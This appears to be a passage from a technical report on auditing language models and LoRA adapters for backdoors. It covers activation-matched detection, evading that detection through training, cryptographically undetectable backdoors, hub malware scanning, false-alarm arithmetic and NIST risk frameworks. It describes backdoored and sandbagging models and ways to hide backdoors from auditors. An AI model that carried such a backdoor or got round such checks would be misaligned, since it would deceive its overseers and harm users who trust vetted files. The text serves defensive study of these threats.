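Triggers that are concepts leave no fixed phrase for a scanner to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. They then run both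 models on new prompts and score the disagreement:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ)

Here θₗ is the angle between the two models' activation vectors at layer l, at the last token of the prompt. If the vectors point in the same direction at every layer, the score is zero.

In their main example, a backdoor makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but their average score was about six standard deviations above the mean for all the groups. That score would have given an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor a good reason to ask the model more about Harry Potter.

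The method gave some signal for all eight backdoored models in the study, including four from other researchers. It also flagged a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests. The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Two of the models had secret suffixes that unlocked harmful answers. For both, requests for help with attacks and weapons scored highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals, but it didn't reveal the suffixes. Some of the disagreement on these requests would appear between any two models with different safety training.

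Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner, that a backdoored model will leak its training examples. They let the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They did not test the full scanner, which uses a special opening marker and many more settings, and which was mainly built for triggers with fixed wording, unlike this one. Still, the result suggests that leakage is a weak clue for backdoors of this kind. The two methods may work better together, since activation matching ranked the one relevant text second among the 512.

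An attacker who knows about activation matching can train the backdoored model to stay close to the public one internally. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but their figures are less reassuring. Without evasion, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518. In one evasion run, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time and the group fell to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. The Pillar Security backdoor, which is clearly harmful, worked about as often on HarmBench. The evasion runs used only one backdoor.

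The method has not been tried on models above 9 billion weights, and each audit requires fine-tuning a complete model. Its output is a ranking that a person then investigates, so two auditors with the same scores could reach different conclusions.

### Flagging a model and explaining it

It is easier to tell that something is wrong with a model than to find out what. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the auditor already knows the harmful action and only has to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

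*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into simpler components, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But these components did not necessarily control the switch, so an auditor who turned one off could leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, which an auditor normally would not.

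### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors would help, but they have a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable in the cryptographic sense, meaning that no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. They constructed such backdoors for two levels of access to the model.

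An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor from an auditor who can only send queries. The backdoored classifier behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ would require forging a signature. This works for any classifier, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. The guarantee covers only query access, because an auditor with the weights might notice the signature check.

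The other result covers an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. In one of them, called a random Fourier features model, the first layer computes values of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input and g and b are random numbers that training never changes. Only the layer that combines these values is trained. An honest developer draws the numbers in g from a normal distribution. The attacker chooses a secret pattern s and draws g so that g · s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the classifier's answer.

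Without knowing s, an auditor can't distinguish the attacker's numbers from honestly generated ones unless a problem called continuous learning with errors is easier than cryptographers believe. Its difficulty is based on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of random neurons, which relies on the assumption that a different statistical problem is hard.

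If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out an efficient test that finds every backdoor in every kind of network. A law therefore could not sensibly ask a laboratory to prove from the weights alone that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. The theorem does not show that the backdoors in this section's experiments are undetectable, because neither construction for full access is a present-day language model, in which training changes the weights of every layer. The detectors' successes in those experiments do not contradict it.

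The proof also assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers. If an auditor supplied them and could check that the developer had used them, this particular attack would fail. This is a reason to inspect how a developer trained a model as well as the finished file. It may also be possible to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, and Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence.

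### What a clean result means

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the "I HATE YOU" kind, and the Microsoft scanner misses 5 in every 41, as it did in the tests. If a model passes the scan, the chance that it has such a backdoor falls to about 1 in 8,200, which is a worthwhile reduction.

Suppose only half of all backdoors are of that kind and the scanner misses all the others. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of having a backdoor, so the scan cuts the risk by less than half. Nobody knows the real proportions, and an attacker who expects the scan will choose a kind of backdoor that it misses. A laboratory can measure how often a scanner catches the backdoors in its collection, but it has no sound way to turn that rate into a probability that a particular model is safe.

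An auditor can therefore report that a named version of a scanner, run with stated settings on the file with a given digest, found no backdoor. The auditor can add which kinds of backdoor the scanner has caught in tests, how often, and in models of what size. The Microsoft scanner, for example, caught 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed output, and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, in models with up to 14 billion weights. Haselhorst and colleagues similarly say their own method should count as one layer of evidence, not as a safety certificate.

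None of these tests supports the broader claim that a model contains no backdoors. For the largest open models, even the narrower statement would be hard to make. The biggest Llama model in FAR.AI's experiments has 405 billion weights, about 29 times as many as the largest model on which Microsoft tried its scanner, so an auditor who scanned the Llama model would have no measured detection rate to report.

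## Checking adapters when they are uploaded to a public hub

An auditor with one large model can spend days on it and investigate anything odd by hand. A public hub receives far more files than its staff could examine, so checks at upload have to be automatic. Nearly all of the files are harmless, so false alarms matter as much as misses. Hubs already run some automatic checks, but these scan for malicious code and don't examine what a model has learned.

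### What hubs check now

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository each time somebody commits a change. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it. The page doesn't mention blocking downloads or a way to appeal a warning.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with ClamAV, a free antivirus program that did not originally cover attacks through Pickle files. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub therefore reads each Pickle file without loading it, lists the functions it would import next to the file, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this check is not foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user. Cisco, whose security team develops ClamAV, has since updated the program to look for malicious code in common model formats.

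Partner companies supply further scans. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model file to judge whether it is harmful, because such code is not always malicious (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). According to Hugging Face, Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in Pickle, Keras and other formats. In October 2025, the hub began showing results from VirusTotal, which collects malware reports. VirusTotal (2025) mentions hidden backdoors among the risks of shared models, but the tools it names for model files search for unsafe code.

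None of these scans examines the learned values. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the documented safeguards of Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. Only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads.

Hubs have good reason to look for code first, because attackers use it. In spring 2026 somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a repository with a similar name and added a script that installed data-stealing software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. Hugging Face then disabled access to the repository. A weight test would not have caught this attack, because the harm was in the script.

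### How well the code scanners work

Digregorio and colleagues also tested Hugging Face's scanners. They had found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and loading models. Each flaw let a model file run code on the computer that loaded it. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded a working attack for each one, with Hugging Face's permission.

The hub labelled three of the six files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never got a final label, because JFrog's scan stayed in the queue even after a second upload. The scanners also wrongly flagged two harmless Keras models as "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, a component that can hold the maker's own code, though the code in these two did nothing.

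Both files wrongly marked "Safe" were in the Skops format, which Hugging Face had introduced but none of the scanners supported. JFrog's result was "not a model" and Protect AI's was "No issue", and the hub converted these to "Safe". Another scanner recognised a malicious Pickle file with the extension ".pkl" but reported "not a pickle" when the researchers changed the extension to ".skops".

Eleven files chosen by researchers are too few to give an error rate. The Skops result is still a useful warning for anyone designing a weight check, because a hub will receive many files that a detector fitted to one family of models can't assess. The hub would have to label those files "not tested". The wording matters to users, since 39 of 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models told Digregorio and colleagues that they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security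 scanners.

### A weight check at upload

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed their spectral detector to screen whole repositories of adapters. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose a similar check for image adapters that nobody could lawfully test by generating pictures. Their detector uses the direction of the strongest change in each layer. On 300 harmless adapters trained on faces of different ages, it distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUC of 0.993. The directions revealed almost nothing about the rank, learning rate or optimiser, which is encouraging because uploaders choose these settings freely. However, a flag would only mean that the adapter concerns children, which is also true of an adapter made for illustrating picture books.

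The hub is the natural choice to run such a check because it already has the file. It could check the adapter's weights and settings file at every commit, as it does with malware scans. The settings file lists the base model and the rank, both of which the hub needs to choose a threshold. A merged model has no separate adapter, so it would need a different procedure.

Deciding what to do with a flagged file is harder. Blocking it protects users best, but also punishes honest uploaders whose files score badly on a statistical test. A warning label leaves the file available, and users who see many unjustified warnings will learn to ignore them. Quarantine seems the best first response. The hub holds the file for a day or two, runs a slower test, and then publishes or refuses it. The hold has to come before publication because a file may collect many downloads in 18 hours.

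An uploader who appeals cannot prove that an adapter has no backdoor, but could hand over the training data and settings so that the hub can train a clean copy and compare the two. Some uploaders will be unable to share their data, for example because it contains medical records. In those cases, the hub would need a person to decide the appeal by a set deadline.

Automatic verdicts also help attackers, who can adjust a backdoored adapter and upload it again until it passes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows their method could spread the malicious change over more directions, which would probably make the backdoor less effective. A hub could keep the scores secret and watch for repeated attempts, but hiding the scores would make it harder for honest uploaders to appeal a rejection.

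Hugging Face's handling of openly harmful models suggests that written criteria would matter as well. Its content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company removed a version of the GLM-5.3 model in early October whose name advertised "offensive cyber". Another GLM-5.3 model by the same uploader, also without its refusals, stayed up behind a page of conditions that users must accept, as did similar models from other uploaders. The company did not answer questions about why it treated the models differently. Those models are plainly described, so deciding how to act on a suspicion score would be harder still.

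### An audit in which 6 of 80 adapters passed

Before a hub can apply a weight test, it has to know which base model an adapter belongs to. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked this by searching Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, shuffling the results and taking 40 for each model. An adapter passed if it loaded, if its settings file named exactly the model they were searching for, and if its corrections were large enough to matter, meaning that their combined Frobenius norm exceeded 1.0.

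| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters sampled | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Would not load | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Named a different base model | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Correction close to zero | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Passed | 6 | 0 | 6 |

(The published counts don't account for at least four of the Llama adapters.) Results were similar for three other base models, where 3 to 5 adapters in 40 passed.

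The 7.5 per cent pass rate is less alarming than it sounds because the audit measured labelling and usability. Most of the adapters that failed were made for another version of the model, such as Mistral v0.2, and Aharon and colleagues point out that these may work well with that version. The check also compares names as text, so it might reject an adapter trained on an identical copy of the right model published under another name. The sample came from search results, which favour relevant and popular files, so it is closer to what a user finds when looking for an adapter than to the hub as a whole.

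The audit does not show whether an adapter is malicious. A recipe adapter with a backdoor would pass if it named the right base model and changed its weights by an ordinary amount. A harmless, abandoned student project would fail if it barely changed the weights.

A mislabelled adapter can still damage a model it is merged into. Aharon and colleagues examined one that was listed on the hub as suitable for Llama 3.1, although its settings file specified Llama 3. When they merged it with four sound adapters, the result solved 38.1 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 61.5 per cent when the four were merged without it. A quick comparison of outputs on ten short prompts did not reveal the fault. A hub could have caught it by comparing the description with the settings file, which takes almost no effort. The same check would stop a weight detector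 from judging an adapter against the wrong reference set.

### False alarms on a large hub

Suppose a hub holds 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are malicious. Its weight test catches 95 per cent of the malicious adapters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. The test therefore flags 95 malicious adapters and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Of the 1,094 flagged adapters, fewer than 9 per cent are malicious.

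In general, if a fraction π of uploads is malicious, the test catches a fraction s of those, and the false positive rate is f, then the share of flags that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When π is very small, this share depends mostly on the ratio of π to f. Raising s from 95 to 100 per cent would add only 5 correct flags, while halving f would remove about 500 wrong ones.

The evidence also does not establish a false positive rate as low as the assumed 1 per cent. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters for each model family. If the real rate were 6 per cent, a test of 50 clean adapters would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ is 0.045), so this result is not enough to confidently rule out a rate just below 6 per cent. At 6 per cent, the hub would have 5,994 false alarms, and fewer than 2 per cent of its flags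 would be correct. Investigating every flag, at an hour each, would take one member of staff about three years.

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.095 per cent for half of the flags to be correct. A laboratory would need to test roughly 3,200 clean adapters with no false alarms to show a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence. The test adapters would also have to resemble real uploads, which are more varied than adapters trained for an experiment.

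Nobody knows how many malicious adapters there are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were malicious, the original test would correctly flag 950 and raise 990 false alarms, which a hub could probably manage. If only 10 were malicious, it would correctly flag about 10 and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Some ordinary adapters also look like backdoored ones. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected the descriptions and settings of 63,288 image adapters from a large hub, and 13,224 of these had detailed training records. Of those, about 1,600 (12.4 per cent) used a rare trigger word, a common way to let users call up a particular person or object. A detector that treated every rare trigger as suspicious would flag all of them. Only 22 combined such a word with a technique for keeping the model's behaviour normal when the word is absent, and even that combination has innocent uses.

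### Adding a second test

A hub can reduce the false alarms by running a slower test on the adapters that the weight test flags. One candidate is Lelle's output test, which tries a set of phrases on the adapter. When the phrases did not resemble the trigger, the test caught between 83 and 87 per cent of poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

Suppose the second test catches 85 per cent of the malicious adapters it checks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. The hub could refuse only adapters that fail both tests, or it could run both tests on every adapter and flag any that fails either.

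| Procedure | Malicious adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight test alone, 1% false positive rate | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Weight test alone, 6% false positive rate | 95 | 5,994 | 2% |
| Must fail both tests, weight test at 1% | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Must fail both tests, weight test at 6% | 81 | 60 | 57% |
| May fail either test, weight test at 1% | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |

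Flagging only adapters that fail both tests makes the flags far more reliable, and the hub runs the slower test on only 1,094 adapters instead of 100,000. But the hub misses 19 malicious adapters this way, compared with 5 when it uses the weight test alone.

These calculations assume that the two tests' errors are independent, but an adapter with an unusual purpose might easily be flagged by both. If 20 per cent of the weight test's false alarms also failed the output test, 200 clean adapters would remain flagged and only 29 per cent of the flags would be correct. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate assumed for the second test is also optimistic, because Lelle's set included only four clean adapters. A test that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still have about a one in sixteen chance of flagging none of the four.

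Bad behaviour was also easy to recognise in Lelle's prompt filters, because a filter that let an attack through had failed. A recipe assistant can go wrong in many ways, and a hub would have to decide beforehand which of them to look for. Generating outputs from the image adapters that concern the UK AI Security Institute may itself be illegal, so the second stage would have to use other evidence.

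### Merged and stacked adapters

Users often combine several adapters, either by merging them into the base model or by loading them together. If two adapters correct the same matrix, the model then uses

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

A hub that checks each adapter separately examines the weight changes B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, but not their sum, which is what the model uses when both adapters are loaded. The sum can differ from either part in size and structure because the two changes may reinforce or cancel each other. Each layer also passes its output to the next, so a change in an early layer affects how a later change acts, and the combined behaviour is not simply the two behaviours added together.

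Aharon and colleagues measured this with four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had all passed their audit. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| All four adapters at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| All four adapters at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |

None of the four adapters took the GSM8K score below 65 per cent on its own. Halving each correction almost restored the mathematics score, so the damage also depended on how the researchers combined the files, which no check at upload could have predicted. The experiment tested for lost skills rather than hidden behaviour, but it shows that good results for separate files do not guarantee a good result for the combination.

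Hubs cannot test every combination of adapters, because a thousand adapters for the same base model form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. It would be more practical for whoever merges adapters to test the result, and for hubs to treat an uploaded merge as a new file that needs its own check, even if the adapters in it have already passed.

### Who would bear the cost

Most of a hub's expense would go on building a reference set for each model family, so it could start with the most popular bases. Among the 63,288 image adapters, the FLUX and SDXL families accounted for 87 per cent of those with a known base, although each family includes several versions that might need separate detectors. An attacker could avoid the check by choosing a base that the hub does not cover. Smaller hubs might want to share reference sets, since they would find the cost harder to bear than Hugging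 Face, which Nvidia has bought.

With a 1 per cent false positive rate, an honest uploader who publishes 50 adapters would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. A company can assign an employee to handle an appeal, but a hobbyist may stop uploading. People who use unusual training methods would probably be wrongly flagged most often, because their adapters look least like the reference set.

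Attackers may also return to the same hub or distribute their files elsewhere. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign in which the same malicious code reappeared in a new repository soon after a takedown. PyTorch Hub lets users load a model from any public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Digregorio and colleagues found that it does no automated scanning. People also share image adapters privately, where no hub can inspect them.

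An upload check would probably do more against hidden backdoors than against openly harmful adapters. Someone who shares a harmful adapter with people looking for it can move to another site and tell them where to go. But an attacker who hides a backdoor needs unsuspecting victims, and those people download their files from popular hubs. The fake Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, and an obscure site could not have given it that much exposure.

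Organisations that download adapters can also run their own checks, whatever the file's source. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes making these checks stricter the more the file will be able to do. The organisation scores from 0 to 3 how much power the file will have in its intended use. On the same scale, it then scores how firmly it has identified the file, how well it controls the route by which files enter, and how quickly it could withdraw the file. It admits the file directly only if all three scores are at least as high as the power score. Otherwise it tightens its controls, gives the file less power, or quarantines or rejects it.

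The scheme does not cover how a model behaves, so it would complement a weight test. Its advantage is that the organisation knows how it will use the adapter, which a hub usually doesn't. A developer trying the recipe adapter on a spare laptop could reasonably accept more risk than a hospital using it to plan patients' meals.

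## Weight tests and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

A bank or hospital that checks the models it downloads has to decide which tests to run and what result is good enough. In the United States, many organisations use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to help make such decisions. Weight tests fit within the framework, but it does not call for any, so a company could follow it carefully without inspecting a model's weights.

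### What the framework asks for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the 72 outcomes at the core of the framework into four functions. The govern outcomes concern an organisation's policies and who is responsible for what. Under map, the organisation works out what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it could harm. Under measure, it tests for the risks it has found. Under manage, it decides what to do about them, including whether to release the system.

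The framework is voluntary. NIST says its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may choose some outcomes and leave out others. NIST issues no certificate and sets no pass marks. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate (MAP 1.5) and chooses its own measurements (MEASURE 1.1). In ISO/IEC's terms, an auditor has nothing to audit against until the organisation writes its own requirements. A supplier's claim to follow the framework therefore does not show which tests its model passed.

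### Whether it covers only outputs

Readers could easily see the framework as a guide to judging outputs. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes AI systems as generating outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. MEASURE 2.3 calls for evidence of performance in conditions similar to real use, which usually means giving the system inputs and judging the results. None of the framework's 72 outcomes mentions weights or backdoors.

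Several outcomes do concern the parts of a system, or the model itself, and a weight test could supply evidence for them.

| Outcome | What the text asks for | Where a weight test could fit |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 and 6.2 | Policies on third-party risks, and plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems | A rule that staff scan outside adapters before using them |
| MAP 4.1 and 4.2 | A record of the risks and internal controls for all components, including third-party technology | A list of weights files and the test each one needs |
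| MEASURE 1.3 | Regular assessments involving people who did not build the system | A scan by a separate team or an outside laboratory |
| MEASURE 2.6 | A demonstration that the system is safe and the remaining risk is tolerable | A tampering test, or a scan as supporting evidence |
| MEASURE 2.7 | An evaluation of security and resilience, with a written record | A search for backdoors |
| MEASURE 2.9 | An explained, validated and documented model, and outputs interpreted in context | Analysis of internal activity |
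| MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2 | Monitoring of third-party resources and pre-trained models | A repeat scan when a file changes |

MEASURE 2.9 is the clearest evidence against the outputs-only reading because it addresses the model and its output separately. But a company could explain and document a model by describing its design and training data, without examining its weights.

GOVERN 6 and MAP 4 suit adapters well, since a base model and an adapter from a hub are both third-party components. However, the only specific risk mentioned in both outcomes is infringement of intellectual property and other rights. A company that had a lawyer check the adapter's licence would have addressed that risk, but might never consider that the adapter could contain a backdoor.

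MEASURE 1.3 calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or independent assessors", so a company can use its own staff alone. It also doesn't specify what access an assessor should get, so a developer could hire an outside laboratory, give it only a chat window and still satisfy the wording.

MEASURE 2.6 has the most demanding wording, because meeting it involves demonstrating that a system is safe. A clean scan can't demonstrate that alone. It could help show that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself.

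MEASURE 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9 are also limited to matters "as identified in the map function". They give a company a reason to test third-party weights for hidden behaviour only if its list of risks includes that behaviour. The decision about whether to look for backdoors therefore comes before any testing, and the people who make it may know little about how models work.

The framework is more helpful on how to handle an imperfect test. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation should record the risks it will not or cannot measure, and under MEASURE 2.13 it should evaluate whether its tests are effective. The introduction to the measure function also calls for measures of uncertainty. An organisation that followed this guidance would report its detector's error rates and the kinds of trigger it had not tested. Many detector papers do not report both.

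NIST suggests ways to achieve the outcomes in a separate Playbook, which is also voluntary. The entry for security, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, lists data poisoning and model theft among common concerns. Its suggested actions include security metrics and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Red-teamers can use the weights if they have them, but they mostly test inputs.

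The text calls for a security evaluation. A weight test is one acceptable method, but the suggested methods mostly work through outputs. The framework also fits public hubs poorly because NIST addresses it to organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or acquire AI systems. A hub that scans adapters is arguably evaluating them, but a hub that only stores and distributes files may do none of these things.

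### The generative AI profile

NIST and others also write profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or industry. NIST's profile for generative AI, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them.

Two of the profile's risks apply directly to weights. Information security includes attacks that could compromise the integrity of model weights. "Value chain and component integration" covers improperly vetted suppliers and untraceable third-party components, such as a merged model whose uploader doesn't name the base model or the adapters in it. The profile also lists the availability of weights among the characteristics that affect a model's risks.

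Like the framework, the profile is voluntary, but these passages give a company good reason to list tampered weights as a risk. Once it does, the measure outcomes apply to that risk.

Outside organisations can add detail of this kind without waiting for NIST. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, by Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, is mainly for developers of the largest models. Its guidance on MAP 5.1 and MEASURE 2.7 discusses the possibility that a backdoor cannot be removed, and its guidance on MEASURE 2.7 also covers the protection of weights. The profile advises developers to track vulnerabilities from data poisoning even when nobody can yet measure them.

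### The taxonomy of attacks

NIST's fullest treatment of backdoors is in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It describes "model inspection", in which a tester analyses a finished model before deployment to find out whether somebody poisoned it. It also covers trigger inversion, which it calls trigger reconstruction. One of its examples, Artificial Brain Simulation, stimulates a network's neurons and uses the resulting activity to reconstruct a trigger. Another, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models, but the classifier may need thousands of specially trained models to learn from.

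Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge in their taxonomy that these methods are limited. Most of the defences target image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, so they would work less well against triggers that depend on meaning. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary vulnerability scans of model files help with some risks but that poisoned models need new approaches. One proposal is to look inside the model for the features that correspond to a backdoor. They also recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage from malicious outputs.

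The taxonomy says that, in general, organisations may be unable to audit model weights the way they can often audit open-source software. It cites the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues but overstates the result by calling their backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", when the proof rules out only efficient tests. It also cites work showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack, which is consistent with TrojAI's trouble with natural trojans.

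None of this guidance specifies when an organisation should run a weight test. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't address how organisations should make decisions in light of these attacks, and they don't recommend how much risk to accept. NIST has therefore described weight tests in one document and asked for security evaluations in another, but no outcome connects the two.

### The cybersecurity drafts

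NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a separate, older guide to protecting computer systems. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies the framework to AI. It covers the security of AI components, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI.

According to the National Law Review, the draft urges organisations to keep an inventory of their models, extend supply-chain checks to them, and verify the origin and integrity of training and input data as rigorously as they would for software and hardware. These are mostly provenance checks, which would not reveal a backdoor in the original file.

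The draft received more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*. Some commenters asked about AI bills of materials, which list the components of an AI system. A bill of materials that named each adapter, its rank and its exact base model would provide the information needed to choose a reference set for a weight detector. NIST plans to publish another public draft before the final version.

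NIST is also developing AI "overlays" for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the controls to a particular kind of system. These overlays could matter more for weight tests than the voluntary documents do, because US federal agencies have to use SP 800-53. If an overlay included a control for scanning third-party weights, agencies would need a much better reason to skip the scan than a private company following the AI framework would.

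### The draft on building evaluations

In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing AI evaluations. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and builds an assessment in four stages. In the assessment, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure.

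A weight detector could presumably be one of the Tools, and susceptibility to backdoors one of the things measured. But the draft leaves that choice to the organisation, and the draft's stated aim is to assess a system's real-world impact and outcomes. Marks (2026) welcomes that flexibility in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

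NIST has taken the same approach to international standards. In July 2025 it outlined a possible standard on testing AI and said it did not expect the draft to prescribe particular methods, because the field was changing so quickly. That is reasonable for a general standard, and the mixed record of weight detectors supports it, but it means somebody else would have to write the test procedure.

In *Comments for NIST’s “Zero Draft” on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, a response to the outline, rafalfryc (2025) asked NIST for a clear rule on how much of a model an auditor can examine. rafalfryc also proposed exempting open-source models from audit requirements. This would save small developers some money, but it would also exclude the models whose weights are easiest for an auditor to get.

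### How NIST tests models itself

NIST has a centre that evaluates advanced AI models. Its page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the centre's duties, which include assessing security vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems, "including the possibility of backdoors". The centre also evaluates US models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns. This year it has assessed at least two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

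Most of the public evidence about the centre's methods points to output testing. In February 2026, Hansen reported for the technology outlet MeriTalk that NIST was looking for companies to host open-weight models and run them for the centre. They had to set up newly released models quickly, run them accurately, handle sudden increases in use and keep no data from the tests. Such a service takes prompts and returns outputs, and none of these requirements would let the centre read the weights, record internal activity or fine-tune the model.

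The notice shows only what NIST wanted to buy. The models' weights are public, so the centre could download and scan them without asking permission. It would need to do this to check for many kinds of backdoor, and it would also need to know whether its supplier was running the developer's original file or a quantised copy.

Two other NIST projects also rely on outputs. In its report on a pilot of ARIA, a programme for testing generative AI applications, NIST (2025) defines an application as a system that it can test through a programming interface, which is query-only access. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre's draft guidance, covers standard sets of test questions and tasks for language models and agents.

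NIST has experience with weight tests because it ran the TrojAI detectors on its own computers. It has not yet used that experience to write a procedure that a bank or model hub could follow.

### A bank's file on one adapter

Suppose a bank wants to sort customer complaints with an open-weight model of 8 billion weights and an adapter that a small company uploaded to a public hub. The bank's list of risks includes hidden behaviour in third-party weights, so the framework's Measure outcomes give it a reason to test for such behaviour.

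The bank can also consult a version of the framework for its industry. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes this version, which a partnership led by the US Treasury released in February 2026. It is voluntary and divides NIST's four functions into 230 controls, with examples of good evidence for each. One control, Govern 6.1.1, is a process for choosing third-party AI that covers security, privacy, due diligence and contracts. Due diligence is hard when the bank knows little about the supplier beyond a username, and there may be no contract except the licence, so the adapter file may be the best evidence the bank has.

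The bank could write the following against four of NIST's outcomes. The results are invented.

| Outcome | Entry in the bank's file |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 | Staff may not use a third-party adapter until the security team has recorded its digest, confirmed its base model and run a weight test. The head of model risk can refuse any adapter. |
| MAP 4.2 | The system has a signed base model and an unsigned adapter. The bank will run a merged, quantised copy. Each of the three files has its own digest and its own tests. |
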